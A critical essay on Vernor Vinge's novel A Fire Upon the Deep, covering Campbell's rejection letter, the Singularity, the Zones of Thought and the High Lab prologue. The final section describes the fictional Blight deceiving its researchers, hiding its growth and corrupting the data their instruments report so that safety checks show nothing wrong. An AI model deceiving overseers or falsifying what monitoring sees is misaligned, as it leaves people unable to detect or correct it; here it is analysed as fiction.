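# How Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep writes around superintelligence

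## The story Vinge was told nobody could write

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is a 1992 science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. It is a space opera, with starships, alien civilisations and a war across much of the galaxy, and its villain is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in every kind of thinking. Vinge (1944–2024) had a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. For most of that time he wrote his fiction in the summers and over Christmas. He did more than anyone else to popularise the idea of a technological Singularity, his name for the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and the future becomes unknowable to us.

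If humans can't understand a mind much smarter than their own, a human novelist has no obvious way to put one in a book.

Authors can fake a good deal of intelligence. A writer can spend a month working out what a detective solves in a minute, look up whatever the detective knows, and make even a wild guess turn out right. But a writer can't give a character a thought that the writer is unable to have. If a character is to come up with a plan that no human would ever find, a human has to find it first. A weak chess player who wants to invent a game for a fictional grandmaster has the same problem, and has to copy the moves from a real one.

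### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

Vinge ran into this problem in 1962, in his last year of high school, when he wanted to write about the first man to have his mind linked directly to a computer. His younger sister thought the plot sounded dull except for the part where the scientists try out the link on a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story and saved the human one, which he considered the important one, for later. John W. Campbell, the most influential magazine editor in the field, bought "Bookworm, Run!" and printed it in *Analog* in March 1966.

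Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee in orange Bermuda shorts whose brain works in tandem with an optical computer in tunnels under northern Michigan. The technicians have mistakenly left the computer connected to the central files of the United States government, and Norman has memorised them all. He runs away because he is afraid of punishment. In under six hours he escapes the most secure installation in the country, dodges a large armed force and stumbles on a Soviet spy ring that American counterintelligence has missed.

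Vinge managed to write this story as a high school student by making Norman superior mostly in memory. When Norman sees a truck or a light aircraft, a paragraph from its manual breaks into the prose. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and gets his ideas about the world from Tarzan and pulp space adventures, so he schemes like a bright child. His best deduction, that the Soviets must be running a better espionage operation than they appear to be, comes to him as a hunch, with only a sketch of the reasoning behind it. The army catches him because he hasn't considered that the link to his computer only works within about fifteen miles. Beyond that, the signal delay puts his brain and the computer out of sync, and his thoughts on the page break down into missile coordinates and then binary digits.

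That limit looks like a small, early version of the novel's premise. A quarter of a century later, Vinge invented a galaxy in which how well a mind can think depends on where it is.

At the end, the general in charge, Pederson, wants to stop the scientists from ever trying the link on a human. He argues that people "can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and mean to do the same to one of their leaders, and he realizes he will have to do it first. The story ends there, before Vinge has an amplified human to describe.

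Vinge never wrote the sequel. According to his note in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he once tried "something similar", and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Other accounts differ. In *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web page from 2005, Campbell rules out Vinge, then himself, then everybody, in three short sentences. In a later retelling, which goes back to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, Campbell turns down a proposed sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" outright. Vinge's wording is preferable because he received the letter, though he too was writing long afterwards.

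Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or write about them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell himself had done in "The Idealists". He added an option Campbell had never mentioned to him, waiting until the superman is senile, which he had seen an episode of the television comedy *Quark* do well. Norman, with his pulp novels and Bermuda shorts, already fits the advice about children.

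James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's reasoning silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), an essay on his blog Classics of Science Fiction. Campbell was printing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and he had also published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which is about superhumans. Harris also argues that a writer does not need to know a mind from the inside. A biologist cannot be a dog, but can study a dog's senses and make a fair guess at what it perceives. Harris's best examples are Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a janitor into a genius, and Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, in which engineered people who need less sleep outwork everyone else.

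Harris is right about those books, and if Campbell meant his letter to cover them, it was too sweeping. But the books all stay within the human range or close to it. Harris more or less says so himself. He expects improved humans to have more of what some people already have, and he finds the transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001* almost impossible to imagine. Vinge was worried about minds well past that range. In a 1993 essay, he distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would be different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of being a dog. A writer can imitate a fast mind by working slowly, but extra time doesn't help with the strong kind, because it differs from ours in more than speed.

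A superhuman character also causes a plot problem, separate from the difficulty of depicting its thoughts. The 2005 page mentions a group of *Star Trek* viewers who got so tired of "All-Powerful Godlike Creatures" ruining plots that they made an acronym of the phrase. If one character can do anything, the others can only wait for it to act. Keeping the superman's thoughts off the page doesn't solve this, so the story also has to limit what the superman can do.

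### The Singularity and the science fiction writers

Vinge thought the letter applied to more than one story. In his note he said that he had tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found himself going over an edge, and that any writer who imagines intelligences greater than our own will arrive at the same place.

He first called this a singularity in 1982, on a panel at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He used the word in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that he lists among his nonfiction as his first published "fling" at the subject. In the key lines, reproduced in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, because nobody on this side of it can see in. Twenty years later he gave a fuller definition in an interview with Jayme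 Lynn Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*. He said that in the fairly near future humans will probably be able to create beings that surpass them in every way we consider people smart and creative. He said this differs from other inventions because the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it.

Vinge made the argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, eleven months after *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out. He thought superhuman intelligence might arrive by several routes: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. In each case, he argued, minds better than ours would speed up progress, and they could make still better minds in less time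 than the last ones took. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 for a machine that could design better machines. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge insisted that superhuman intellect is the essential part of the Singularity. Without it, fast technical progress would give people more riches than they could absorb, but people would still be in charge, and a novelist could still write about them.

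In the essay, Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to stay true to known science, were perhaps the first to feel any of this concretely, because they "try to write specific stories about all that technology may do for us". An economist can stop at a curve that shoots upward, but a novelist has to know who the characters are and what they want. As these writers extrapolated further, they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier authors could put the unimaginable millions of years away, and Vinge cited Olaf Stapledon, the British author of *Star Maker* (1937), a history of the whole cosmos. By the 1980s, the most careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once looked like a subject for post-humans, he wrote, and now even interplanetary ones did.

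This is one writer's account of himself and his colleagues, and many authors kept writing about galactic empires without apparent difficulty. Vinge's claim applies only to writers who try to get from the present to such an empire one plausible step at a time, and who find that the steps lead through machines or people cleverer than they are. He told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly run into this difficulty independently.

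Vinge felt this problem more keenly than most because of what he liked to write. In the same interview, he said his taste for hard science fiction conflicted with his taste for stories on Stapledon's scale, with interstellar empires. Such empires, if they came about at all, now seemed to him to belong to a post-human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human.

### Ways around the wall

The simplest way out is a catastrophe. In the *Omni* piece Vinge wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war somewhere in between, so that the world stays intelligible. By 2003 he had widened this to any disaster big enough to set civilisation back technologically, and he noted that this gives the storyteller odd mixtures of high and low technology that a reader can still picture. A tyranny can also keep the world intelligible by holding technology back. The review site The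 Alexandrian traces how often a central authority does this in Vinge's earlier fiction, as in "The Peddler's Apprentice", which he wrote with Joan D. Vinge, and his novel *The Peace War* (1984).

This works, but it has a major drawback. The author wanted a grand future, and he has to destroy it repeatedly to keep it under his control.

Another method is to let progress continue but hide its results. Vinge told Blaschke that in a lot of hard science fiction you can spot where the author adds something to keep the background intelligible. Either the superhuman minds haven't appeared yet, or something forcibly keeps them offstage or limits them, "so you can still have a story about human-size characters".

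Vinge's most thorough use of the offstage method is *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to *The Peace War*. Both novels depend on the bobble, a spherical force field that nothing can penetrate and inside which no time passes. Some people are in bobbles during the twenty-third century and come out to find the Earth empty, with no explanation left behind. The few hundred survivors use their bobbles to skip forward in time, collecting stragglers, until they have travelled some fifty million years and perhaps have enough people to restart civilisation.

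The plot is a murder mystery. Somebody has shut Marta Korolev, one of the organisers, out of the group's bobble, and she lives out decades alone on the empty planet while her friends skip them in an instant. Wil Brierson, a detective from around the year 2100, has to find out who did it. The characters also argue about what became of everyone else. Some believe that humanity passed through the Singularity, while one insists that aliens wiped it out, and Vinge never settles which is right. Those who entered their bobbles latest own the best machines and remember how fast things were changing at the end. The reader therefore sees the approach to the possible Singularity through several witnesses who left at different times, and nobody in the book has seen what lies beyond it.

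This solves Campbell's problem almost completely, since the novel has no superhuman for Vinge to get wrong, but also none to meet, fear or fight. The bobbles carry the humans from before the event to long after it, skipping the event itself.

The third method is the Zones of Thought, which Vinge invented for the series that includes *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The Zones are regions of the galaxy whose physical laws set different limits on thought, so that superintelligence is possible only in the outermost one. He called the device a gimmick, and "a very tunable restriction on progress". The Alexandrian's critic explains well why it is more than a convenience. Plenty of authors decide that certain technologies won't work in their future without explaining why. Vinge made the restriction part of the universe, where it varies from place to place and the characters know about it and argue over it.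 Superhuman minds can therefore live at the same time as the human characters, instead of only in the past or future, and the distance between them can shrink.

Vinge didn't claim that such physics was very believable. He told Blaschke that realistic space opera takes "some almost fantastical assumptions".

### The writing of the novel, and its plot

The Zones first appeared in print in "The Blabber", a novella Vinge wrote over the Christmas break of 1987/88 and published in 1988. It is set after the novel, though he hadn't yet worked out the novel's events in detail. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, the introduction to an annotated electronic edition, Vinge recalls that he was on leave in the academic year 1988–89 and finished a first draft of most of the book in about twelve months. Half of that draft, he recalls, gave him so much trouble that he had to plan it again. About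 a quarter of the manuscript file was private notes to himself, which the electronic edition made public. Tor Books published the novel in April 1992, and the following year it won the Hugo Award in a tie with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*.

The story takes place at least fourteen thousand years from now. The Straumli Realm is a human civilisation in the Beyond, a zone where ships can travel faster than light. Humans from the Realm open an ancient archive at the High Lab, their research station in the outermost zone, the Transcend, and awaken the Blight, a hostile superintelligence. One ship escapes with the Olnsdot family, many sleeping children and Countermeasure, a device from the same archive. It lands at the bottom of the Beyond on Tines' World, whose doglike natives think only in packs. Followers of the tyrant Flenser, led by Steel, kill the parents. Steel keeps the Olnsdots' son,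 Jefri, while their daughter, Johanna, reaches a rival ruler, Woodcarver.

Ravna Bergsndot is the only human employee at Relay, a hub of the Known Net, the galaxy's message network. Old One, a Power (a superintelligent being of the Transcend), takes an interest in the disaster and rebuilds a dead spacefarer, Pham Nuwen, as its agent. The Blight destroys Relay and kills Old One, which leaves fragments of its mind, the godshatter, in Pham. He and Ravna flee aboard the *Out of Band II* with two plantlike traders, Blueshell and Greenstalk, and head for the children. The Blight enslaves whole civilisations, anti-human fanatics destroy Ravna's home, Sjandra Kei, and three fleets follow the ship. On Tines' World the crew helps Woodcarver defeat Steel, and Pham sets off Countermeasure. The Slow Zone, the region that contains Earth and where no machine reaches human intelligence, expands over thousands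 of light years. The expansion destroys the Blight and wrecks thousands of other civilisations. Pham dies, and Ravna and the children are stranded.

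## The four zones and what each one allows

In Vinge's galaxy, the laws of physics change with distance from the centre. Further out, minds can be more complex, machines can think better and ships can travel faster. These changes divide the galaxy into four roughly spherical shells, called the Zones of Thought. The characters talk about the zones like depths of water, with the core at the bottom and the rim at the top, so a ship heading for the core is going down.

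### From the core outward

The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic centre. Human-level thought fails there, and only simple creatures and simple machines can function. A ship that strayed in would almost certainly never come out, because its crew, if they lived, would no longer be clever enough to fly it. Nobody in the novel goes there, since a story needs at least one character who can follow what is happening. But the Depths place human intelligence on a scale, and a reader who accepts that people would have the minds of animals at the bottom of the galaxy will more easily accept that something at the top could be much more intelligent than people.

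The Slow Zone comes next, and Earth is in it. Nothing there travels faster than light, and no machine reaches human intelligence. Jo Walton's *A Finite Future* (2011) adds that real nanotechnology, the building of things with molecule-sized machines, is also physically impossible there. People who live in the Slow Zone cannot know they are in a zone, and take it for the whole universe. Stories set there have to be about ships that take decades to travel between stars, crews who sleep through the trip, and civilisations that rise and fall with nobody close enough to help. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview from about the time of the third Zones novel, Vinge said that civilisations there often collapse.

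Vinge's own forecast of the Singularity is also false in the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. In the novel, people on Earth can never build minds greater than their own unless they leave the zone first. *Publishers Weekly*'s review of the first edition described minds in the Slow Zone as "fairly limited".

Above the Slow Zone is the Beyond, where ships can travel faster than light and a machine can be a person. The critic John Clute (2020), in his introduction to a new edition, describes it as the home of millions of species over billions of years. Humans are a minor species there, all descended from a single Norwegian group. Because a ship can reach another star in hours and the Known Net carries messages between civilisations, the Beyond can have trade, gossip, diplomacy and war on a galactic scale. Vinge thought the Singularity had made it impossible for him to write this kind of story,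 and setting the novel in the Beyond lets him write one.

Readers disagree about how clever the machines of the Beyond can be. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes them as superhuman, but two years earlier Walton wrote in Reactor's *The Net of a Million Lies* (2009) that nothing there takes more than human-level intelligence. Brown's *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) summarises "The Blabber" as having superhuman beings in the Beyond and does not mention a zone above. The disagreement is understandable, because the Beyond isn't uniform. Its inhabitants distinguish a Bottom, a Middle and a High Beyond, with the Top next to the Transcend. Machines near the Bottom are not much better than those of the Slow Zone, those in the Middle roughly match people, and those near the Top can be much better than people at many things.

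Machines improve much more than biological brains do from the Slow Zone up to the Top, so the humans of the Beyond think and behave like the book's readers. If everyone became a genius on leaving the Slow Zone, Vinge would have had no characters with ordinary human minds for his space opera.

The Transcend, where the Powers live, is the outermost zone and has no known ceiling. Civilisations from the upper Beyond keep moving up to join them, and then mostly stop dealing with those they left. Vinge told Gizmodo that the Transcend has more variety than our idea of empires suggests, including beings like plants, "if you can imagine superintelligent plants". Human bodies and brains still work in the low Transcend, so people can visit or do research there. But a novel can't be set in the Transcend for long, because the residents do things that no human character could understand or take part in.

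### Speed as a measure of thought

Ships in the Beyond travel in a series of short jumps, and their computers have to calculate each jump before it happens. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* quotes a passage in which the *Out of Band II* makes ten jumps a second in the Middle Beyond, each covering a thousandth of a light-year. At that rate it would cover 36 light-years an hour, or about 315,000 a year. In the Slow Zone, no ship could cover more than one light-year in a year.

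A ship travelling at 36 light-years an hour can cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in less than four months, instead of the 100,000 years it would take at the speed of light. The novel's human characters can therefore live through an entire interstellar war.

The crew could choose longer jumps, but they would take so long to calculate that the ship would be slower overall. The ship's speed therefore depends on how quickly it can compute. It leaves Relay at almost fifty light-years an hour, which would mean about fourteen jumps a second if each jump is the same length. As it descends, each calculation takes longer and the ship slows down. At 3.6 light-years an hour, a jump of the same length would take a second to calculate, ten times as long as in the Middle Beyond.

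Paul Kincaid, in *In Deep*, an interview with Vinge, says that the zones limit the speed of travel and, "implicitly", the speed of thought. Vinge made the connection explicit in the jump drive. He can mention the ship's speed instead of explaining how much thinking a region allows, and a reader who has picked up the rule knows that a falling speed means less intelligent machines. The speed is a guide only to the machines, though, since Ravna and Pham are as clever at 20 light-years an hour as they were at 50.

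The drive stops working at the surface of the Slow Zone, before it has slowed to the speed of light. It would reach that speed if each thousandth of a light-year took nearly nine hours to calculate. Below the surface, a trip that would take an hour in the Middle Beyond takes at least 36 years. Ships that work near the Bottom therefore often carry a ramjet, a slower-than-light engine that collects its fuel from the thin gas between the stars, and equipment for freezing the crew.

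The Slow Zone impairs automation as well as the drive. Vinge used "automation" to mean computing that does its work without being a conscious person, and the ships of the Beyond depend on it for almost everything. The LessWrong essay *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* describes what happens to the *Out of Band II* when it gets stuck in the Slow Zone. In the Beyond, its crew could give it a simple instruction and leave it to carry out a complicated task, but in the Slow Zone it loses most of that ability. Other technology fails more gradually. In "The Blabber", antigravity material from the Beyond still works in the Slow Zone but wears out in a few years.

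A mind in the Transcend can partly get around this by designing a machine for use at the Bottom. When Ravna sees such a device, she reflects that nothing about it can be sentient, because that would break the rules of the place, but that it will make the best possible use of whatever nature allows there. So a Power can send down machines it has designed, but it can't go down itself and remain a Power.

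The borders between the zones also move. In the novel, the zones are shrinking at 710 metres a second. Lorrey (1997), in *A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, reproduces a calculation by Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, who put this at about 2,000 light-years in a billion years (it is nearer 2,400). Over an eighty-year life, the border would move about 1.8 billion kilometres, a little more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, which nobody in an interstellar civilisation would notice.

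The surface of the Slow Zone also has storms, which are much more dangerous because a surge can swallow a ship that hasn't changed course. Clute singles out the chapter in which this happens and the ship barely escapes. In a Usenet post, *Fire on the Deep, zones*, Pearlmutter (1997) compared the zones to states of matter. He imagined particles that interfere with computing, packed solid in the Depths, liquid in the Slow Zone, a thinning gas in the Beyond and absent from the Transcend. The comparison accounts for the borders quite well. A solid has a sharp, stable surface, like the edge of the Depths. A liquid has waves, like the top of the Slow Zone, and a gas thins into vacuum with no definite edge, as the Beyond does into the Transcend. Vinge never confirms any mechanism. The characters have theories about who or what made the zones, and Countermeasure, the device from the High Lab, works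 by deliberately moving a border.

The zones affect the plot because the main characters travel down. Clute points out that ambition in this galaxy normally runs outward and upward, while the story runs the other way. With every day of the voyage, the *Out of Band II* gets slower and its machines get stupider, and the same happens to the ships the Blight sends after it. So the Blight can pursue the heroes with warships, but not with the full mind it has in the Transcend.

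### From a wall in time to a border in space

Vinge told Gizmodo that the series makes the Singularity a matter of space instead of time, with each zone a different stage. In his 1993 essay, an opaque wall lies across the future. Everyone is on the same side of it at any given time, so a writer has trouble putting people like us and the minds that come after them in the same story. In the novel, the wall lies beyond the Top of the Beyond, so Powers on one side exist at the same time as shopkeepers and librarians on the other.

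This changes what the characters can know. Nobody on Earth has seen a Singularity, so we can't say what usually happens, but people in the Beyond have watched many of their neighbours go through one, and they keep records. The Known Net registers what it calls a Class Two perversion, a Power that preys on the Beyond, about once a century, and such Powers normally last about ten years. People in the Beyond can't see inside a Power, but they have a rough idea of how often Powers appear and how long they last, much as we do with earthquakes. Because they have past cases to judge by, they can be confident and wrong about the Blight in a way that characters in a story set just before an unprecedented event could not.

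Because of the zones, the Singularity doesn't happen to everybody. A civilisation usually becomes superhuman by moving up into the Transcend, and its neighbours can stay where they are. Small parties can go up, work for a while and come home if nothing goes wrong, as the Straumli researchers at the High Lab plan to do.

Vinge called the zones "very tunable" in his interview with Blaschke, just after mentioning the older method, a disaster, which has to affect everyone in the story. The zones let him choose how advanced a scene is by choosing how high up it takes place. Tines' World lies at the Bottom, so one war there can include medieval castles, a crippled starship and a few clever gadgets. "The Blabber" takes place on a colony world just inside the Slow Zone, where traders from the Beyond offer advanced technology for cultural artefacts to people whose ancestors came from the American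 Great Lakes. Vinge even thought his 1976 novel *The Witling*, whose humans travel slower than light, could join the series with very little distortion, as a story from the border between two zones.

Vinge connected the exchange of time for space with Fermi's paradox. The galaxy has a vast number of stars, and a ship moving at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, a small part of its age. If other civilisations exist, some should have had time to get here, but we see no sign of any. Vinge told Blaschke that the Singularity is a mystery about near-future time and the missing aliens are a mystery about interstellar space, and that the two are almost "the dual of each other". In mathematics, two statements are dual if swapping certain terms turns each into the other. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), Vinge similarly called Fermi's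 question the "space-like analog" of wondering about our own future.

The Singularity and Fermi's paradox both concern what happens to a civilisation after it reaches our stage. The Singularity is about our own future, while Fermi's paradox is about older civilisations, which should already have passed this stage and be somewhere in the sky.

The zones offer an answer to the Fermi paradox. Earth is in the Slow Zone, and older civilisations have moved out to where their machines work better, so they have little reason to return to a place that would cripple them. The matt.sh review adds that the zones explain why one expanding superintelligence hasn't taken over the whole galaxy. This is the hardest part of the paradox for a writer who believes such minds are coming, because a civilisation at our level might never leave home, but it is harder to see why a superintelligence wouldn't spread.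 In Vinge's galaxy, it would lose its intelligence as it moved inward.

The zones only partly answer the real Fermi paradox. They explain why nobody has visited Earth better than they explain why we see no sign of anyone. Light crosses the borders between zones, so an astronomer on Earth could perhaps see what the inhabitants of the Beyond had built. The Slow Zone should also have its own civilisations, with radio transmitters. Vinge told McCauley that he had no idea what the answer was, and that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

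### The objection that the zones are arbitrary

Vinge never explains why thinking gets easier farther from the galactic core, though some readers have tried to work it out.

A limit on how fast signals can travel would explain the zones' slow starships, and it might explain slow computers, but it wouldn't explain why a brain would stop working in the Depths. The matt.sh review suggests such a limit and acknowledges this difficulty. A nerve cell takes around five thousandths of a second to pass on a signal, and light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so light would have to slow down something like ten million times before it delayed anybody's thoughts. Delays do matter in real brains. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.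 But those signals travel along nerve fibres at far below the speed of light, so a speed limit for starships wouldn't affect them.

Clute supposes instead that atomic interactions themselves run faster further out. He traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region that has hampered electrical and chemical processes since before humans existed, and everyone on Earth suddenly becomes more intelligent. Such a change would affect the brain, but it would affect everything else too. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the problem in his essay *Universal Fire*, using an L. Sprague de Camp fantasy story whose hero enters a magical world where matches from Earth won't light. Yudkowsky objects that the same chemistry keeps the hero alive, so he should drop dead. By the same reasoning, a law that interferes with atoms enough to stop a person thinking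 would probably stop the person's heart first.

Pearlmutter had a more ingenious answer. He noticed that a ship in the novel carries one third of a one-time pad, a random key as long as the messages it protects, which no amount of computing can break. When Pham asks why people don't use public-key encryption, which needs no courier, the others laugh at him. Pearlmutter asked why it wouldn't work. If computers in the Beyond were simply faster than ours, codes would get safer, because a longer key adds a little work for the code-maker and much more for the code-breaker. If the breaker has to try every possible key, for instance, twenty extra binary digits cancel out a millionfold increase in speed.

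Pearlmutter concluded that the zones differ in which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Computer scientists sort problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For the class they call P, the work grows manageably. For the hardest problems in a larger class, NP, every known method takes far too long once the problem is fairly big. In his reading, the Slow Zone allows P, the levels of the Beyond allow harder and harder problems, and the Depths don't allow even P. In the Transcend, machines can solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve given unlimited time. He thought Vinge, who taught computer science, had made a joke by basing a cosmology on the theory of computing instead of on physics.

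The one-time pad is weaker evidence than Pearlmutter thought. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard, so a cleverer species might simply have found a way to solve them. But he was probably close to what Vinge had in mind. A message in *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, a 1999 exchange about the prequel, reports that Vinge had suggested elsewhere that the zones are limits on computation. The participants applied this idea to the prequel's list of failed technologies. Weak computing would explain the absence of AI, the trouble with large programs and perhaps the limits on extending life, but it was less obvious why it would prevent nanotechnology.

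Yudkowsky's objection about the match applies even to this version. A law couldn't restrict computation alone, because computation isn't a separate ingredient of the world. Brain cells and liver cells run on the same chemistry, so a law that stopped only the brain cells would have to depend on which cells were thinking.

The physics of the zones doesn't work, and Vinge didn't pretend it did. He told Gizmodo that the zones rest on an essentially magical assumption and that in reality "we're all in the Slow Zone". He presumably meant that there is no Beyond to go to. He can't have meant that superhuman machines were impossible, since in 2011 he told Ottinger, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that he still expected the Singularity by 2030, barring a catastrophe. He also said he wanted to please both readers who treat the technical parts as "opaque magic" and readers who like to think about the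 science, and that he might end up pleasing neither. One contributor to the 1997 discussion *A Fire Upon the Deep ending* called the cap on intelligence the one impossibility a reader has to accept to enjoy the story.

The zones are an arbitrary law, but they seem fair because Vinge makes his heroes live by them as well as his villains. An arbitrary law is a cheat when it turns up only to get the author out of trouble. The zones strand the main characters, slow their ship and leave Ravna, a librarian, with a library she can barely use.

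Yudkowsky's first complaint about the novel, in *Zones of Thought* (1996), a message to a mailing list, was that there was something the Powers didn't know. He wrote that a genuine Power would understand the zones well enough to rewrite them whenever it liked, and that the only reason Vinge's Powers can't is that the novel required it. He didn't object to the physics, since it only assumes that there is something about the universe we don't know. Crosby (1996), in *Zones of Thought*, replied that zones are about boundaries, and that Yudkowsky's Powers would make even intelligent galaxies look like ants.

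Neither can prove the other wrong, since intelligence may or may not have limits that no amount of cleverness can get around. But Yudkowsky was right that the difficulty had moved to the law that even gods can't break. Vinge needed that law to have gods and humans in the same book, and he had to ask the reader to take it on trust.

In return, the zones solved most of Vinge's problem. A character who can do anything ruins a plot, and no Power can do whatever it likes below the Transcend. The background also stays intelligible, because the characters can cross the galaxy without turning into something else. The zones don't help Vinge write down a superhuman thought, which Campbell had called impossible, but they limit how often he has to try. He has to try only when a Power intervenes in the Beyond or lower, or when the story enters the Transcend. The novel opens at the High Lab in the low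 Transcend, where a superintelligence is about to wake.

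## The High Lab: how the researchers awaken the Blight

The narrator of *A Fire Upon the Deep* opens the prologue by asking how to explain and how to describe, then admits that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails." By convention, an omniscient narrator knows everything in the story and can enter any character's head, but Vinge's is daunted from the start.

According to the matt.sh review, this line is Vinge himself wondering, before the story starts, how he is going to write it. That is plausible, because even an omniscient narrator knows only what the author could think of, which was Campbell's objection. Vinge concedes that the reader won't get the Blight's thoughts as the Blight thinks them. But he doesn't promise to keep the Blight offstage, and within a few pages he briefly writes from its point of view.

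The narrator soon uses the phrase in a different sense, remarking that "the omniscient view" isn't really self-aware, and that people make too much of self-awareness anyway. By this point a computer network is watching over the lab, and the remark fits the network better than a storyteller. Vinge has moved the reader from an all-seeing narrator to an all-seeing machine without announcing it.

### An old library

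The archive lies underground on a dead world in the low Transcend. It is about five billion years old, older than the Earth. The Straumli researchers set up the High Lab on the surface to dig into it, and they bring their families, which they would not have done if they had believed the place was dangerous. In the novel's first chapter, 309 children lie asleep aboard the ship that escapes. They are all the lab's children except Johanna Olsndot and her brother, Jefri.

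Vinge gives the researchers' reasons in a voice close to their own. They reason that they are only humans playing with an old library, that their own automation is clean, and that they will pick and choose carefully so as not to get burned. The library isn't alive and has no automation of its own, which matters because automation in the Transcend can be far more than human. The narrator says it "should be safe", and a little later that the new network is "surely safe", where "surely" suggests that they haven't checked.

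Each of these reasons is sound on its own. The archive is inert, and Ravna later tells Pham that nothing in such archives is sentient. The researchers' mistake is to judge the archive by itself. Its instructions do nothing on their own, but the laboratory is full of capable people who can carry them out.

The archive's "recipes" are instructions for building data structures, programs and machines. As the matt.sh review points out, the researchers can open the deeper levels of the archive only by building what it specifies. Once they let the archive inform their own automation, that automation is no longer clean, so they lose their main safeguard before they notice.

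The researchers also find the archive a friendly place, with layers of translation keys to lead them along, and they think it will make Straum famous. An archive built to help future readers would look like this, but so would one built as bait.

Next they build a local network, faster than anything at home, and keep adding and altering nodes, following further recipes. The computers they brought with them now serve only as front ends to machines that nobody at the lab designed, though the researchers believe that they are running the network.

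People in the Beyond know about this kind of trap. Ravna says that archives can hold things that can become sentient "if only some naive young race will believe their promises", and she thinks the Straumers fell for documentation that claimed miracles. But only about one perversion a century appears among millions of species, so any one team can feel safe.

Nothing obvious happens when the network passes human intelligence. This is partly because, as the narrator says, most automation works far better as part of a whole and doesn't need to be self-aware, even when it is as capable as a person. So no machine announces itself, and there is no moment when a researcher could notice a new mind in the network.

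The network also hides itself on purpose. SuperSummary's study guide describes a later scene where Ravna and Blueshell explain that malicious programs in the Transcend can manipulate their creators by corrupting the data that reaches them. If that happened at the High Lab, the researchers' instruments would have kept showing that all was well. More checks would not have helped, because the researchers would have run them on the same machines.

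### Two programs in hiding

Vinge uses two programs in the network that have become conscious to tell the reader what the researchers don't know. SuperSummary identifies them as digital remnants of Johanna's parents, Arne and Sjana Olsndot, a trader and a popular writer on archaeology. The matt.sh review takes them for splinters of the process that builds the Blight. SuperSummary is probably right, since Pham speaks of Arne and Sjana as ghosts inside Countermeasure at the end of the novel.

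The two programs are hiding inside the thing they fear, and they speak a few words at a time. One remarks that they should not be, the other asks whether it means talking like this, and the first replies, "Talking at all."

Then they reason about their own survival. One says the evil is barely three days old. The other replies that their existence still proves something. A superintelligence ought to notice two stray people in its own mind, and if it hasn't, perhaps something is hiding them. The other concludes that the humans must have found more in the archive than a great evil, and the first suggests they may have found two.

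The programs' detective work is good, but an ordinary clever person could do it. They can't explain the mind around them, so Vinge doesn't have to explain it either. They know that it has deceived the humans and means to destroy them, which is all the reader needs to know at this point.

### The last hour

After this conversation the narration shifts to the Blight's point of view and calls it "the newborn". One of Vinge's ways around Campbell's rule was to write about supermen as children, and he does this with the Blight, introducing it when it is a few days old and overconfident.

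Vinge describes how fast the newborn Blight thinks but leaves out most of its thoughts. At first, each hour is longer for it than all the time before. The hours then shrink to minutes and the minutes to seconds, until each second is as long as all the time before. Taken literally, this means its total experience at least doubles every hour at first and every second later, so the doubling time falls by a factor of about 3,600.

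Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Growth is much faster if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes an hour and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times, in hours, are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to two, so infinitely many doublings fit into two hours. Vinge taught mathematics, and mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity like this a singularity.

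Near the end, Vinge writes that more changes at the High Lab in five or ten seconds than in ten thousand years of a human civilisation, which makes the Blight at least thirty billion times as fast as human history. The reader sees mould curling out of every wall and learns that something enormous is happening, but learns almost nothing about what it is.

Vinge narrates in more detail as the Blight speeds up. He covers the building of the network in a few sentences but spends about two hundred words on the last second of one ship.

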